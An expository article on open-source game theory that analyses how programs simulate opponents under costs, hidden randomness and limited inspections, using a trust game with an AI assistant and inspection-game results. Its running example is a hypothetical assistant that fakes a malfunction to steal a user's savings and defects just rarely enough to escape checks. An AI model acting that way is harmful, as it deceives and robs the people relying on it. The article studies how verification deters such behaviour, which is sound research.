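# Costly and partial simulation of opponents in open-source games

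## What is an open-source game, and why can simulating an opponent be costly or incomplete?

In an open-source game, or program game, each player submits a computer program that can take the other players' source code as input, and the programs then choose the actions that determine each player's payoff. For instance, a charity might publish the code of the AI system that allocates its donations so that another donor's system can read the code before committing its own money. Researchers proposed the idea in the 1980s and reinvented it more than once. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) gave it the form that most later work uses. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) named the field open-source game theory and also applied it to institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studied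 language models in this setting.

A program can read its opponent's source code, or it can simulate the opponent by running the code and observing the result. In practice, simulation is seldom free or complete. It takes money and time, the code may use randomness that the simulation does not reproduce, and the code's owner may disclose only part of it. A player facing these limits may simulate only some of the time. Can that player still retaliate effectively? Retaliating here means responding to a defection seen in simulation in a way that leaves the opponent worse off than cooperation would have.

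### Two games and some vocabulary

The first game is a trust game from *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023). Alice has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest, and a company, Bobble, offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If she trusts the assistant and it cooperates, the money earns $50,000, which she and Bobble split. If Bobble has instructed it to defect, the assistant fakes a malfunction and takes all $150,000. Alice can also walk out, declining the offer. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. Here the payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's listed first.

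| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A player with a mixed strategy chooses actions at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose Bobble has the assistant defect one time in ten. Alice then gains an average of 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 100 = 12.5 by trusting it. If it defects one time in five, her average gain is zero, and if it defects more often than that, she loses money on average.

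A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only their own. In every Nash equilibrium of the trust game, Alice walks out. If there is any chance that she trusts the assistant, Bobble does better by defecting (150 rather than 25), and Alice can foresee this. Both get nothing, although each could have had 25.

Letting one player commit first would solve the problem. In a Stackelberg game, a leader fixes a choice and a follower sees it before responding. If Bobble leads and commits to cooperating, Alice trusts Bobble, who gets 25. If Bobble commits to defecting, Alice sees this and walks out, and Bobble gets nothing.

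The second game is the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs that Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, uses.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting raises a player's payoff by one whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Moving first does not help, because a leader who commits to cooperate gets 0 when the follower defects anyway. The players need a conditional commitment of the form "I cooperate if you do".

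How strong the condition can be depends on the minimax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because a player whose opponent is certain to defect can defect too. In the trust game it is 0 for both players. Folk theorems, a family of results about repeated games, show that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that leave everyone above the minimax, because the others can punish a deviator in later rounds. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two such players can therefore sustain mutual cooperation, with a payoff of 3 each.

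### The program that checks for a copy of itself

Tennenholtz obtained the same kind of result in a game played only once. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the two submitted programs are identical and defects otherwise.

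When both players submit this program, the texts match and each player receives 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, the other player's program defects, and the deviator gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by submitting a different program. The code already contains the punishment, which in a repeated game would come only in the next round.

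The construction extends to any finite game. Tennenholtz's general program stores a target outcome and, for each player, the strategies the others can use to hold that player to the minimax payoff. It compares its own text with every other program's. If all the texts match, it plays its part in the target outcome, and if one player's text differs, it joins the others in punishing that player. Such programs can sustain every feasible set of payoffs that gives each player at least the minimax payoff.

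That includes some unequal arrangements. With the payoffs above, suppose one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60 percent of the time. The first averages 1.8 and the second 3.4. Both do better than 1, so copy-checking programs can enforce the arrangement. They cannot enforce one in which the first player always cooperates and the second always defects, because the first would get 0 and could secure 1 by defecting.

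Comparing the programs' texts makes the scheme easy to break. The game theorist Caspar Oesterheld told Filan (2026) in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that an extra space is enough. Writing "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate" also breaks it if the other player wrote the same rule in the opposite order. Both programs then defect, and each player receives 1 even though both wanted to cooperate. To avoid this, they must agree on the exact text beforehand, which is hard for people who write complicated programs separately and at different times. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld had already called the equilibrium fragile and unlikely to arise in practice.

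Looser tests of the text can be fooled. Oesterheld told Filan about an early tournament in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words. As Oesterheld remembers it, the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

### Running the opponent, and the regress

A player cares about what the other program will do, and the wording of its code is a poor guide to that. One alternative is to prove how the program will act. Critch and colleagues study a program that defects unless it finds a proof, below a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other once the permitted length is large enough, and differences in spacing or phrasing need not prevent this. But proofs require a program that one can reason about, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that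 it may be impossible to prove much about the output of a large neural network. Running the network is easy by comparison, and a program that responds to what it observes in the run gives the same response to any two opponents that act alike.

The obvious program of this type runs the opponent's program to see how it plays against this one, cooperates if that program cooperates, and defects otherwise. It works well if one player submits it first and the other then chooses a response, because the second player gets 3 by submitting a program that cooperates and 1 by submitting one that defects.

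Now let Ann and Ben both submit it at the same time.

1. Ann's program needs Ben's action, so it runs Ben's program.
2. Ben's program, inside that run, needs Ann's action, so it runs a copy of Ann's program.
3. The copy of Ann's program needs Ben's action, so it runs a copy of Ben's program, and so on.

When two programs simulate each other, each copy waits for the one below it, and there is no lowest copy, so neither program ever produces an action. With three players, every program has two others to run, so the number of copies doubles at each level, from two at the first to four at the second and 1,024 at the tenth. Cooper and colleagues call this growth a hydra.

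*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on proofs because of this regress, although it regards a completed simulation as a kind of proof about the program. Tennenholtz had avoided the regress by admitting only programs without loops, which always halt. Others keep simulation but modify the game or the programs. Fortnow reduces the payoff as running time increases, and Oesterheld gives each program a small probability, called the grounding probability, of acting immediately without simulating.

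### How simulation falls short of free and full inspection

Seven departures from free, complete and mutual inspection matter for retaliation, and they can occur together.

The regress disappears when only one player can simulate the other. Kovařík and colleagues let Alice run the program of Bobble, the assistant, but Bobble cannot simulate Alice. Alice can therefore make her trust depend on what Bobble will do, while Bobble cannot respond to anything she does in secret. This one-way threat is enough in the trust game, where only Bobble is tempted to cheat. It would achieve little in the prisoner's dilemma, because a self-interested simulator defects whatever the simulation shows.

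The same model attaches a fee to simulation, such as the $7,000 that Alice pays a programmer to run the assistant in a sandbox. Because of this fee, the threat of simulation can't keep the assistant honest every time. If it did, Alice would learn nothing from checking, so she would save the $7,000 and trust blindly, and Bobble could then safely defect. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that in many standard leader-follower games, even a small cost of observing the leader makes equilibrium payoffs the same as if the leader's action were invisible. The trust game is less badly affected, since it has an equilibrium in which Alice simulates at random and Bobble usually, though not always, has the assistant cooperate.

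The time spent examining a program reduces a player's payoff, and the size of the loss depends on the program. In Fortnow's model, every step of computation multiplies the player's payoff by a factor slightly below one. A threat that relies on a very long simulation is therefore not credible, because the player who carries it out loses more by waiting than the check can protect.

Some simulations reveal the probability of each action but not the action itself. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors by drawing each move at random. An opponent with pure-strategy simulation can also predict the draw, and so wins every round. With mixed-strategy simulation, the opponent learns only that each move has a probability of one third, which is useless. Hidden randomness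 weakens retaliation because the simulated player can defect just rarely enough that punishing it is not worthwhile. In the trust game above, suppose Alice learns that the assistant defects one time in five. She does no worse on average by trusting it than by walking out, so she has no reason to leave. If she stays, Bobble averages 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 150 = 50, twice what it would get from honest cooperation.

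A player who can run only a limited number of simulations may not know whom to punish. In a three-player game that Cooper and colleagues construct, the first player can punish either of the others but can simulate only one of them. It simulates the second player and sees it defect. The second player may have cheated first, or may be punishing the third player for cheating, and the first player cannot tell which from a single simulation.

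When simulations can be nested only to a limited depth, retaliation unravels from the end. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, consider two agents who watch one simulation of their own prisoner's dilemma before playing it. The simulated agents have no simulation to watch. An agent who has seen the simulation knows that it is in the real game and that nobody will respond to what it does next, so it defects. Cooperation inside the simulation then goes unrewarded, and mutual defection remains the only equilibrium outcome.

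The last departure is a noisy or coarse signal. Duclaux and colleagues give the examples of a deployed model that others can query but not inspect, and of agents who know only that they come from the same model family. An agent that retaliates on such evidence will sometimes punish a cooperator and sometimes spare a defector. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) showed that even slight noise in observing a first mover can eliminate the advantage of moving first. The advantage disappears because Alice, the follower, attributes any sign of defection to error and ignores it if she is certain that Bobble's assistant cooperates, which leaves Bobble free to defect.

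A reply, *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, traced the result to the assumption that nobody randomises. Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium, which is close to the outcome with perfect observation when the noise is small. If the leader sometimes does choose differently, the follower can't dismiss an unexpected signal as easily. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) let the second mover in a contest choose how precise a signal to pay for, and found a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

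## How often does a player simulate when each simulation must be paid for?

Kovařík and colleagues turn an ordinary two-player game into a simulation game by giving one player, the simulator, an extra action. With this action, the simulator pays a fee c, learns what the other player's program will do, and plays the best response. Let u(a, b) be the simulator's payoff in the original game when it plays a and the other player plays b. If the simulator simulates against b, it earns the maximum of u(a, b) over all actions a, minus c. The other player receives its usual payoff for playing b against that best response and pays none of the fee.

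In the trust game, Alice's best response is to trust an assistant that will cooperate and to walk out on one that will defect. The new action, with a fee of $7,000, adds a third row to the table. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars, as before.

| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

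The new row depends on strong assumptions. Alice's simulation always predicts correctly, including the result of any random draw. Kovařík and colleagues describe this assumption as often unrealistic in their 2024 paper. Bobble cannot simulate Alice in return, and it chooses the assistant's code without knowing whether she will simulate the assistant. The assistant either cannot detect a simulation or cannot act on what it detects.

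Alice also always best-responds to what she sees, so she cannot make threats she would rather not carry out. She might like to warn Bobble that she will leave even an honest assistant unless she gets more than half the profit. But once she has seen the assistant cooperate, she prefers taking 25 to leaving with nothing, and Bobble knows it. She can retaliate only by walking out on a defector, which is in her interest anyway. Kovařík and colleagues assume that she best-responds to keep a first analysis simple, and they acknowledge that this limits where their results apply.

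### Solving the trust game at a fee of $7,000

If Alice always simulated, the assistant, Bobble, would stay honest, but she would then get 25 by trusting it blindly and only 18 by simulating. If she always trusted it blindly, Bobble would defect and collect 150. Neither strategy is stable, so both players must randomise in any equilibrium where they do business.

Alice simulates with probability p and otherwise trusts blindly, and Bobble has the assistant defect with probability d. A player is willing to randomise only between actions with the same expected payoff, which gives one equation for each player.

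For Bobble, cooperating brings 25 whether or not Alice simulates. Defecting brings 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. The two are equal when

25 = 150 × (1 − p),

so 1 − p = 1/6 and p = 5/6.

For Alice, trusting blindly brings 25 × (1 − d) − 100 × d. Simulating brings 25 × (1 − d) − 7, because she pays the fee every time but never loses her savings. The first terms cancel, and the two are equal when

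100 × d = 7,

so d = 0.07.

Alice's average payoff is 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25 from either action, which is more than the zero she would get by walking out. Bobble's average payoff is 25. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and both players do better than in the original game.

In about 775 of 1,000 such deals, Alice simulates the assistant, sees that it is honest and hires it. In 155 she trusts it without simulating, and it turns out to be honest. In 58 she simulates, catches it defecting and declines the deal. In the remaining 12 or so she trusts it without simulating and loses her savings. Honest cooperation without fees would bring her 25 per deal. She averages 8.75 less, of which 5.83 is fees, 1.75 is profit she misses because the assistant was not honest, and 1.17 is stolen savings. Bobble still averages the same 25 that it would get if it could bind itself to honesty, because its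 rare successful thefts exactly make up for the deals it loses when Alice catches it.

Alice simulates just often enough to make Bobble indifferent between defecting and cooperating honestly. Compared with cooperating, Bobble gains 125 by defecting if Alice does not simulate and loses 25 if she does. The rate is the gain divided by the sum of gain and loss, here 125/150, or about 83 percent. Kovařík and colleagues derive the same expression for cheap simulation in general, and show that when the simulated player could defect in several ways, the one with the highest ratio of gain to loss sets the rate. Suppose, again as an illustration, that Bobble could also skim, which would leave it with 60 and Alice with −10 if she trusted it. A rate of 35/60, or about 58 percent, would be enough to deter skimming alone. Alice already simulates more often than that to deter outright theft, so skimming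 would bring Bobble an average of 10, compared with 25 for cooperating.

When Alice simulates with probability exactly 5/6, Bobble does equally well by cooperating or defecting, and it defects seven percent of the time. If she simulated slightly more often, cooperating would be strictly better for Bobble. Alice might well choose a slightly higher rate if she could announce it in advance, but in this game Bobble can only guess what she will do.

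The old equilibrium, in which Alice leaves, still exists. If Bobble always has the assistant defect, Alice would pay 7 to simulate and learn that she should leave, which she can do without paying. If she always leaves, Bobble gets nothing regardless of its code, so it has no reason to change it. Giving Alice the ability to simulate therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Both players prefer the equilibrium with simulation, but the definition of an equilibrium gives them no reason to expect each other to play it.

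A lower fee makes the bad equilibrium harder to sustain but doesn't remove it. Without simulation, a defection rate of 20 percent is enough to make Alice leave. With a fee of 7, she prefers simulating to leaving as long as the assistant defects less than 72 percent of the time, since 25 × 0.28 = 7. With a fee of 1, the threshold rises to 96 percent. When simulation is free, she leaves only if she is certain the assistant will defect, and even then she does no better than if she had simulated.

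If a subsidy made simulation profitable for Alice, she would simulate every time. Bobble would then be a Stackelberg leader whose choice she always sees, and it would choose honesty. In their 2024 paper, Kovařík and colleagues doubt that the simulated player could arrange such a subsidy in practice. Someone paid to inspect a program will be tempted to inspect it carelessly and keep the money saved.

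### What the information is worth to Alice

The equation for Alice is an instance of a general rule about the value of information, which is how much knowing the other player's action raises the simulator's expected payoff, before the fee. Kovařík and colleagues calculate this value by taking the simulator's average payoff when it can choose the best response to each possible action separately, then subtracting its average payoff when it must choose a single best response to all of them.

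The value of information must equal the simulation cost c whenever the simulator randomises between simulating and not simulating. By definition, simulating earns the best payoff available without simulating, plus the value of information, minus c. The simulator randomises only if both options earn the same payoff, so the last two terms must cancel.

- If the value of information is below c, some other action earns more than simulating, so the simulator never simulates.
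- If it is above c, simulating earns more than every other action, so the simulator always simulates.
- Only if the two are equal can the simulator do both.

The simulated player is just unpredictable enough to make the value of the information gained by simulating equal to its cost. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always the best response, so this value is zero however unpredictable the other player is.

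The rule also shows how high the fee can go before simulation stops. Applying the definition to the trust game illustrates this. If Alice knows what the assistant will do, she averages 25 × (1 − d), because she collects 25 from an honest assistant and avoids a dishonest one. If she does not know, she can trust it and average 25 − 125 × d, or walk out and get zero. Trusting is better when d is below 0.2.

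- For d up to 0.2, the value of information is 25 × (1 − d) − (25 − 125 × d) = 100 × d. Knowing saves her from theft.
- For d above 0.2, it is 25 × (1 − d). She would otherwise have left, and knowing lets her profit from the honest assistants.

The value of information is zero when Bobble is certain to cooperate, rises to a maximum of 20 when it defects one time in five, and falls back to zero when it is certain to defect. If the fee is above 20, simulating isn't worthwhile whatever Bobble does, so Alice never simulates, and the only equilibria left are those in which she walks out.

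Comparing simulation with a random choice gives the same limit on the fee. Suppose Alice doesn't simulate, but trusts the assistant with probability one fifth and walks out otherwise. She averages 5 if it cooperates and −20 if it defects. Simulating at a fee of 20 gives her the same payoffs, 25 − 20 = 5 and 0 − 20 = −20. At any higher fee, she does better with the random choice, whatever the assistant does.

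The value of information equals a fee of 7 at defection rates of 0.07 and 0.72, but only the lower rate supports an equilibrium with simulation. At 0.72, Alice is indifferent between simulating and walking out, and she never trusts without simulating. An assistant that defects then gets nothing, while one that cooperates gets 25 whenever she simulates. Bobble would therefore make the assistant honest rather than keep the rate at 0.72.

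### Why a lower fee need not mean more simulation

Below a fee of 20, lowering the fee further does not make Alice simulate more. The equation that determines her rate of simulation, 25 = 150 × (1 − p), contains only Bobble's payoffs, and Bobble does not pay the fee. The fee appears in Alice's own equation, 100 × d = c, which determines how often the assistant defects. The table illustrates this with four fees. The first three rows show the equilibrium with simulation, and no such equilibrium exists at the fee in the last row.

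| Fee | Alice simulates | Assistant defects | Alice's payoff | Bobble's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 times in 6 | 1% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 5 times in 6 | 7% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 5 times in 6 | 15% | 6.25 | 25 |
| 25 | never | 20% or more | 0 | 0 |

When the fee falls from 15 to 7, Alice's payoff rises by 10. Of this, 6.67 comes from lower fees, since she pays the fee five times in six, and the other 3.33 comes from the assistant defecting half as often. Bobble's payoff stays the same until the fee passes 20, when Bobble loses all of it.

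Kovařík and colleagues prove a version of this for every finite two-player game. A finite number of fees, called breakpoints, divide the range of possible fees into intervals. For any equilibrium at a fee inside an interval, every other fee in that interval has an equilibrium with the same simulator strategy, and the simulated player's probabilities change linearly with the fee across these equilibria. As in the trust game, the simulator has to keep the simulated player indifferent, and the simulated player's payoffs do not depend on the fee. Each extra dollar on the fee lowers the payoff of simulating by a dollar, and the simulated player's behaviour has to make up for it.

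The theorem covers only the ranges between breakpoints. At a breakpoint the simulation rate can jump, as Alice's does from 5/6 to zero. The trust game has unusually few breakpoints. Their number can grow exponentially with the number of actions, as Kovařík and colleagues show with a game in which two friends want to meet and must each pick one of several cafés. In such a game even a modest change in the fee may cross several breakpoints. A game can also have more than one equilibrium at the same fee, and the players might move from one to another when the fee changes.

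To let Alice simulate less often, one would have to change Bobble's payoffs. In the 2024 paper's trust game, Bobble gets 100 instead of 150 for an undetected theft and 20 instead of 25 for honest work. The simulation rate p then satisfies 20 = 100 × (1 − p), so it drops to 80 percent. If the payoffs stay fixed, lowering the cost of simulation makes Bobble honest more often but doesn't change how often Alice simulates.

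### The same problem in economics

The economist Felix Várdy had studied nearly the same situation in *The Value of Commitment in Stackelberg Games with Observation Costs* (2004). In Várdy's games, a leader moves first, and a follower can pay a small cost to see the leader's exact move. A follower who doesn't pay learns nothing about the move. The leader corresponds to the simulated player, the follower to the simulator, and the observation cost to c. Várdy asked how this cost affects the value of commitment, the extra payoff a leader gets when the follower sees the leader's move, compared with a game in which both move at once.

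In pure equilibria, where nobody randomises, the value of commitment disappears however small the cost of observing the leader is. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) explains why. The follower correctly expects one particular action from the leader, so it does not pay for an observation that would only confirm it. The leader knows that nobody is looking and chooses as if both were moving at once. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) reports that, if the cost is low enough, there is also a mixed equilibrium that preserves the value of commitment in full.

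Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer illustrate the difference with a small game between two competing firms. The first firm chooses a moderate or large output, and the second chooses a moderate or small one.

| | Follower: moderate | Follower: small |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: moderate | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| Leader: large | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader does better with a moderate output whatever the follower does, and both get 6. If the follower sees the leader's choice for free, the leader picks the large output, the follower cuts back, and the leader gets 7, so commitment is worth 1 to the leader.

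Now suppose that looking at the leader's output reduces the follower's payoff by 0.1. (This illustration uses the payoffs from Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's game, in which chance decides whether the follower can see the leader's output.) If the follower were certain that the leader would produce a large output, it would produce a small output without looking. The leader could then switch to a moderate output and get 10. So in the only pure equilibrium, both produce a moderate output and get 6.

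In one mixed equilibrium, the leader chooses the large output 95 percent of the time and a moderate one otherwise. The follower pays to simulate the leader three times in four, and otherwise produces little without simulating. The leader earns 7 from a large output whether or not the follower simulates, and an average of 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = 7 from a moderate one. The follower averages 2.1 whether it simulates or not. The leader therefore keeps the whole value of commitment, as Bobble does in the trust game by averaging the full 25. Also as in the trust game, the rate of simulation does not depend on the cost. It stays at three in four for any cost below two thirds, while the leader's chance of choosing a moderate output is half the cost.

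However, the game has a second mixed equilibrium in which the leader averages only 6. The leader chooses a moderate output 90 percent of the time, and the follower looks two-thirds of the time and otherwise produces moderately. Although the follower looks often, the leader gains nothing from moving first. The follower's output when it isn't looking matters as much as how often it looks. A leader who tries a large output unobserved gets 7 if the follower produces little by default, but 4 if it produces moderately.

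This way of preserving commitment works only if the leader is willing to randomise, and some leaders are not. Morgan and Várdy study contests, such as lobbying campaigns, in which players choose how much effort to spend on winning a prize and the second player can pay to see the first player's effort. Effort can take any value, and under standard assumptions the first player always has a single best amount. The first player therefore won't randomise, and the second player never pays to look. Commitment is then worth nothing if looking has any positive cost, even if mixed strategies are allowed. The proof assumes that the leader's payoff is strictly concave, meaning that it curves downward everywhere. Alice's threat to walk out would break that condition even if the assistant could steal any amount, because Bobble's payoff would drop abruptly at the amount that made her leave.

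Luck can replace deliberate randomising as a reason to look. In what Morgan and Várdy call a tournament, the second player pays to see the first player's result, which depends on both effort and chance. A long jumper can predict how hard a rival will try but not how far the rival will land, so the result is still worth seeing. Commitment keeps its full value if the cost of looking is low enough.

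Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that in real life the follower can rarely be sure of the leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality, so looking has some value, and the leader has a reason to behave as if someone might look. Morgan and Vardy's 2013 article reached the compatible result that commitment regains its value when players are boundedly rational, for instance when they sometimes make mistakes but are less likely to make mistakes that would lower their payoffs more.

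Experiments with human players suggest something similar, though the size of the cost matters. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that in Morgan and Várdy's 2004 laboratory games, leaders kept the value of commitment when observation was cheap and lost it when observation was expensive.

Uncertainty about the other player can even make constant simulation stable. Suppose that one company in ten is crooked and always has its assistant defect, that the other nine act in their own interest as Bobble does, and that Alice cannot tell which kind she faces. Even if the other nine always cooperate, Alice faces defection ten percent of the time, which makes the value of information 10. The fee is only 7, so she simulates every time, and the nine self-interested companies, knowing this, all cooperate. She averages 25 × 0.9 − 7 = 15.5, against 12.5 if she trusted blindly, so she has no reason to stop simulating.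 If fewer than seven percent of companies were crooked, the others would defect just often enough to bring the overall rate up to seven percent, and Alice would go back to simulating five times in six.

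## Can occasional simulation back a threat when constant simulation is unaffordable?

Until now Alice has decided in private whether to simulate, and Bobble has had to guess. In an open-source game she can leave the decision to a program and publish it. The program simulates the assistant at a fixed rate, p, and responds to the result in a fixed way. Bobble reads the program before choosing the assistant's code. According to *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, inspecting code permits credible commitments that players in an ordinary game cannot make. Alice's program commits her to how often she checks as well as how she responds to a defection, so it keeps simulating even when she would rather save the fee.

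### How high the rate must be

The simulated player gets G if it cooperates. If it defects, it gets A when the simulator does not simulate and −K when the simulator does, because the simulator then retaliates. K is zero if retaliation leaves the defector with nothing, and positive if retaliation leaves it with a loss.

A player who defects averages (1 − p) × A − p × K. Cooperating is at least as good if

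G ≥ (1 − p) × A − p × K,

which rearranges to

p ≥ (A − G) / (A + K).

This is the deterrence condition. The numerator is the temptation, which is how much more a player gets from an unseen defection than from cooperation. The denominator is how much being simulated changes a defector's payoff.

With K at zero and the trust game's payoffs, the condition gives a threshold of 125/150, or five in six, the same as before. Publishing the simulation rate therefore doesn't lower the rate required. But if the published rate is slightly above the threshold, Bobble cooperates every time, and the program keeps simulating even though it never catches a defection.

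The simulation cost c does not appear in the condition and affects only whether simulating at rate p is worthwhile for the simulator. If cooperation is worth V more to the simulator than walking out, the simulator comes out ahead as long as the expected cost, p × c, is below V, which means c must be below V/p.

### The trust game with a published rate

The trust game of Kovařík and colleagues can illustrate the condition, though they do not make this calculation themselves. Payoffs and fees are again in thousands of dollars. Suppose first that Alice can only walk out on a defector, so K is zero. At a fee of 7 and a simulation rate just above 5/6, her fees average about 5.83 per deal and the assistant always cooperates. She averages about 19.2, compared with 16.25 without commitment. Her fees are the same as without commitment, so the gain of 2.92 comes from avoiding stolen savings and missed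 profits. Bobble gets 25 either way.

Commitment also raises the highest fee Alice can afford, from 20 to 25 ÷ 5/6 = 30, because the assistant no longer has to defect now and then to keep her simulating. At a fee of 28, she would lose 3 per deal by simulating every time but gain 1.67 by simulating five times in six.

At a fee of 40, even five simulations in six cost more than the deal brings in, so Alice needs a stronger threat than walking out. Suppose that Bobble puts down a deposit of K, which Alice's program can destroy if a simulation shows that the assistant would defect. Otherwise Bobble gets the deposit back, even after a theft, since a theft looks like a malfunction and only a simulation can tell the two apart. The highest affordable cost is now

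25 × (150 + K) / 125 = 30 + K/5.

With a deposit of 100, this comes to 50, and the required simulation rate falls to 125/250, or one half. Alice then expects to pay 20 per deal in fees and keep a surplus of 5, whereas simulating every time would lose her 15. Occasional simulation can therefore support a deal that constant simulation would make unprofitable.

### Inspectors who announce their plans

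Game theorists knew the advantage of announcing a rate of checking long before anyone applied it to programs. In an inspection game, one player has promised something, such as keeping to an arms treaty, and the other can check at a cost. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, let the inspector announce a mixed strategy in advance. The other player cannot openly threaten to cheat, because it has already promised not to.

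Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, calls this inspector leadership and proves a general result for games in which each player has two actions. The result requires that the inspector prefers to check only if the inspectee cheats, and that the inspectee prefers to cheat only if the inspector does not check. The inspector must also do better at the critical rate when the inspectee complies than when it cheats. The inspector's best commitment is then the same inspection rate it would use without commitment, but the inspectee now complies with certainty. This makes the inspector better off and leaves the inspectee's payoff unchanged. Substituting G, A and −K into von Stengel's formula for the rate gives the deterrence condition, and substituting the trust game's payoffs gives the two figures for Alice, 16.25 and about 19.2.

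At exactly the critical rate, the inspectee is indifferent between complying and cheating. Maschler assumed that an indifferent inspectee does what suits the inspector, and observed that a slightly higher rate would bring the inspector almost the same payoff without that assumption. Von Stengel explains that the assumption is harmless because compliance is the only response consistent with equilibrium. If an indifferent inspectee cheated, the inspector would always want to raise the rate by a tiny amount, so no rate would be its best choice.

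Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, trace the field back to the disarmament problems of the 1960s and conclude that leadership applies naturally to it. Much of this carries over to programs, because a published program is an announced strategy. Bobble only needs to read the simulation rate in it, without running anything, so the two programs avoid an endless regress.

But in an open-source game, Bobble can make an announcement too. Suppose Bobble moves first and publishes an assistant that it can no longer change and that defects at random slightly less than 7% of the time. At a fee of 7, Alice does best to trust the assistant without simulating it. She averages about 16.25 and Bobble about 33.75, well above the 25 Bobble gets when Alice moves first. Each player would therefore like to make the commitment that the other has to accept. Maschler could let the inspector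 commit first because a state that has signed a treaty can hardly announce how often it will violate it.

If the two submit their programs at the same time, the old failure is still possible. Duclaux and colleagues point out that programs which ignore each other's code and play a pure Nash equilibrium of the original game also form a program equilibrium. A program that always walks out and an assistant that always defects are one such pair. Alice can rule out this outcome by publishing first.

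### A fixed number of simulations

Many inspectors have a fixed number of inspections rather than a fee for each one. In von Stengel's main model, the inspector has m inspections to spread over n periods, and the inspectee can count how many are left. Suppose there is one inspection for three periods, the inspectee wants to cheat once for a reward of 1, and the penalty for being caught is also 1. By von Stengel's formulas, the inspector uses the inspection in the first period with probability 1/4. If the inspection is still unused, the inspector uses it in the second period with probability 1/3, and otherwise in the third. The overall probabilities for the three periods are therefore 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

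If the inspector can commit to these probabilities, the inspectee complies until the inspection has happened and then cheats. Half the time the inspection comes in one of the first two periods and leaves a period free for cheating, so on average the inspectee gains 0.5 and the inspector loses 0.5. If a caught violation harms the inspector half as much as an uncaught one, the inspector loses 0.8 on average without commitment, while the inspectee still gains 0.5.

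The inspector in this model may not know whether the inspectee cheated in a period without an inspection. Von Stengel proves that the inspector doesn't need this information if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward, because the best inspection rate then depends only on how many periods and inspections remain. A program that repeatedly plays the same opponent is in a similar position, because it learns nothing from the rounds in which it doesn't simulate.

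A program with a limit of ten simulations poses no threat after the tenth, so an opponent who keeps count will wait until then to cheat. The program can avoid this by deciding at random before each deal whether to simulate, with the same probability each time. Von Stengel suggests something similar for treaties, which could set an overall frequency of inspections instead of a number.

Limited capacity is also a problem when a simulator faces many opponents at once. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies how to divide a good among several people when each wants as much as possible and the person dividing it can learn the truth about only some of them. The best scheme combines targeted random audits with changes to the amounts people receive.

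Both measures have counterparts in the trust game. Suppose Alice employs twelve assistants from different companies and can simulate only three, chosen at random. The simulation rate is then 1/4, and the deterrence condition requires a deposit of 350 from each company. If the companies can put down only 100, she can instead lower the stakes by entrusting each assistant with less than 29 percent of the usual sum. This reduces the temptation enough for three simulations to deter all twelve.

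### Simulating less and punishing more

A harsher punishment can replace some of the simulation because K is in the denominator of the deterrence condition. The table shows this for the trust game at a fee of 40.

| Deposit at risk (K) | Rate needed | Average fees per deal | Alice's payoff | Highest affordable fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 in 6 | 33.3 | −8.3 | 30 |
| 100 | 1 in 2 | 20 | 5 | 50 |
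| 475 | 1 in 5 | 8 | 17 | 125 |
| 1,100 | 1 in 10 | 4 | 21 | 250 |
| 12,350 | 1 in 100 | 0.4 | 24.6 | 2,500 |

In the first row, Alice would walk out and get zero. In the rows below, halving the simulation rate requires doubling 150 + K, so the deposits quickly become very large while the savings shrink. Going from one simulation in ten to one in a hundred saves Alice 3.6 per deal but requires Bobble to risk more than $11 million extra.

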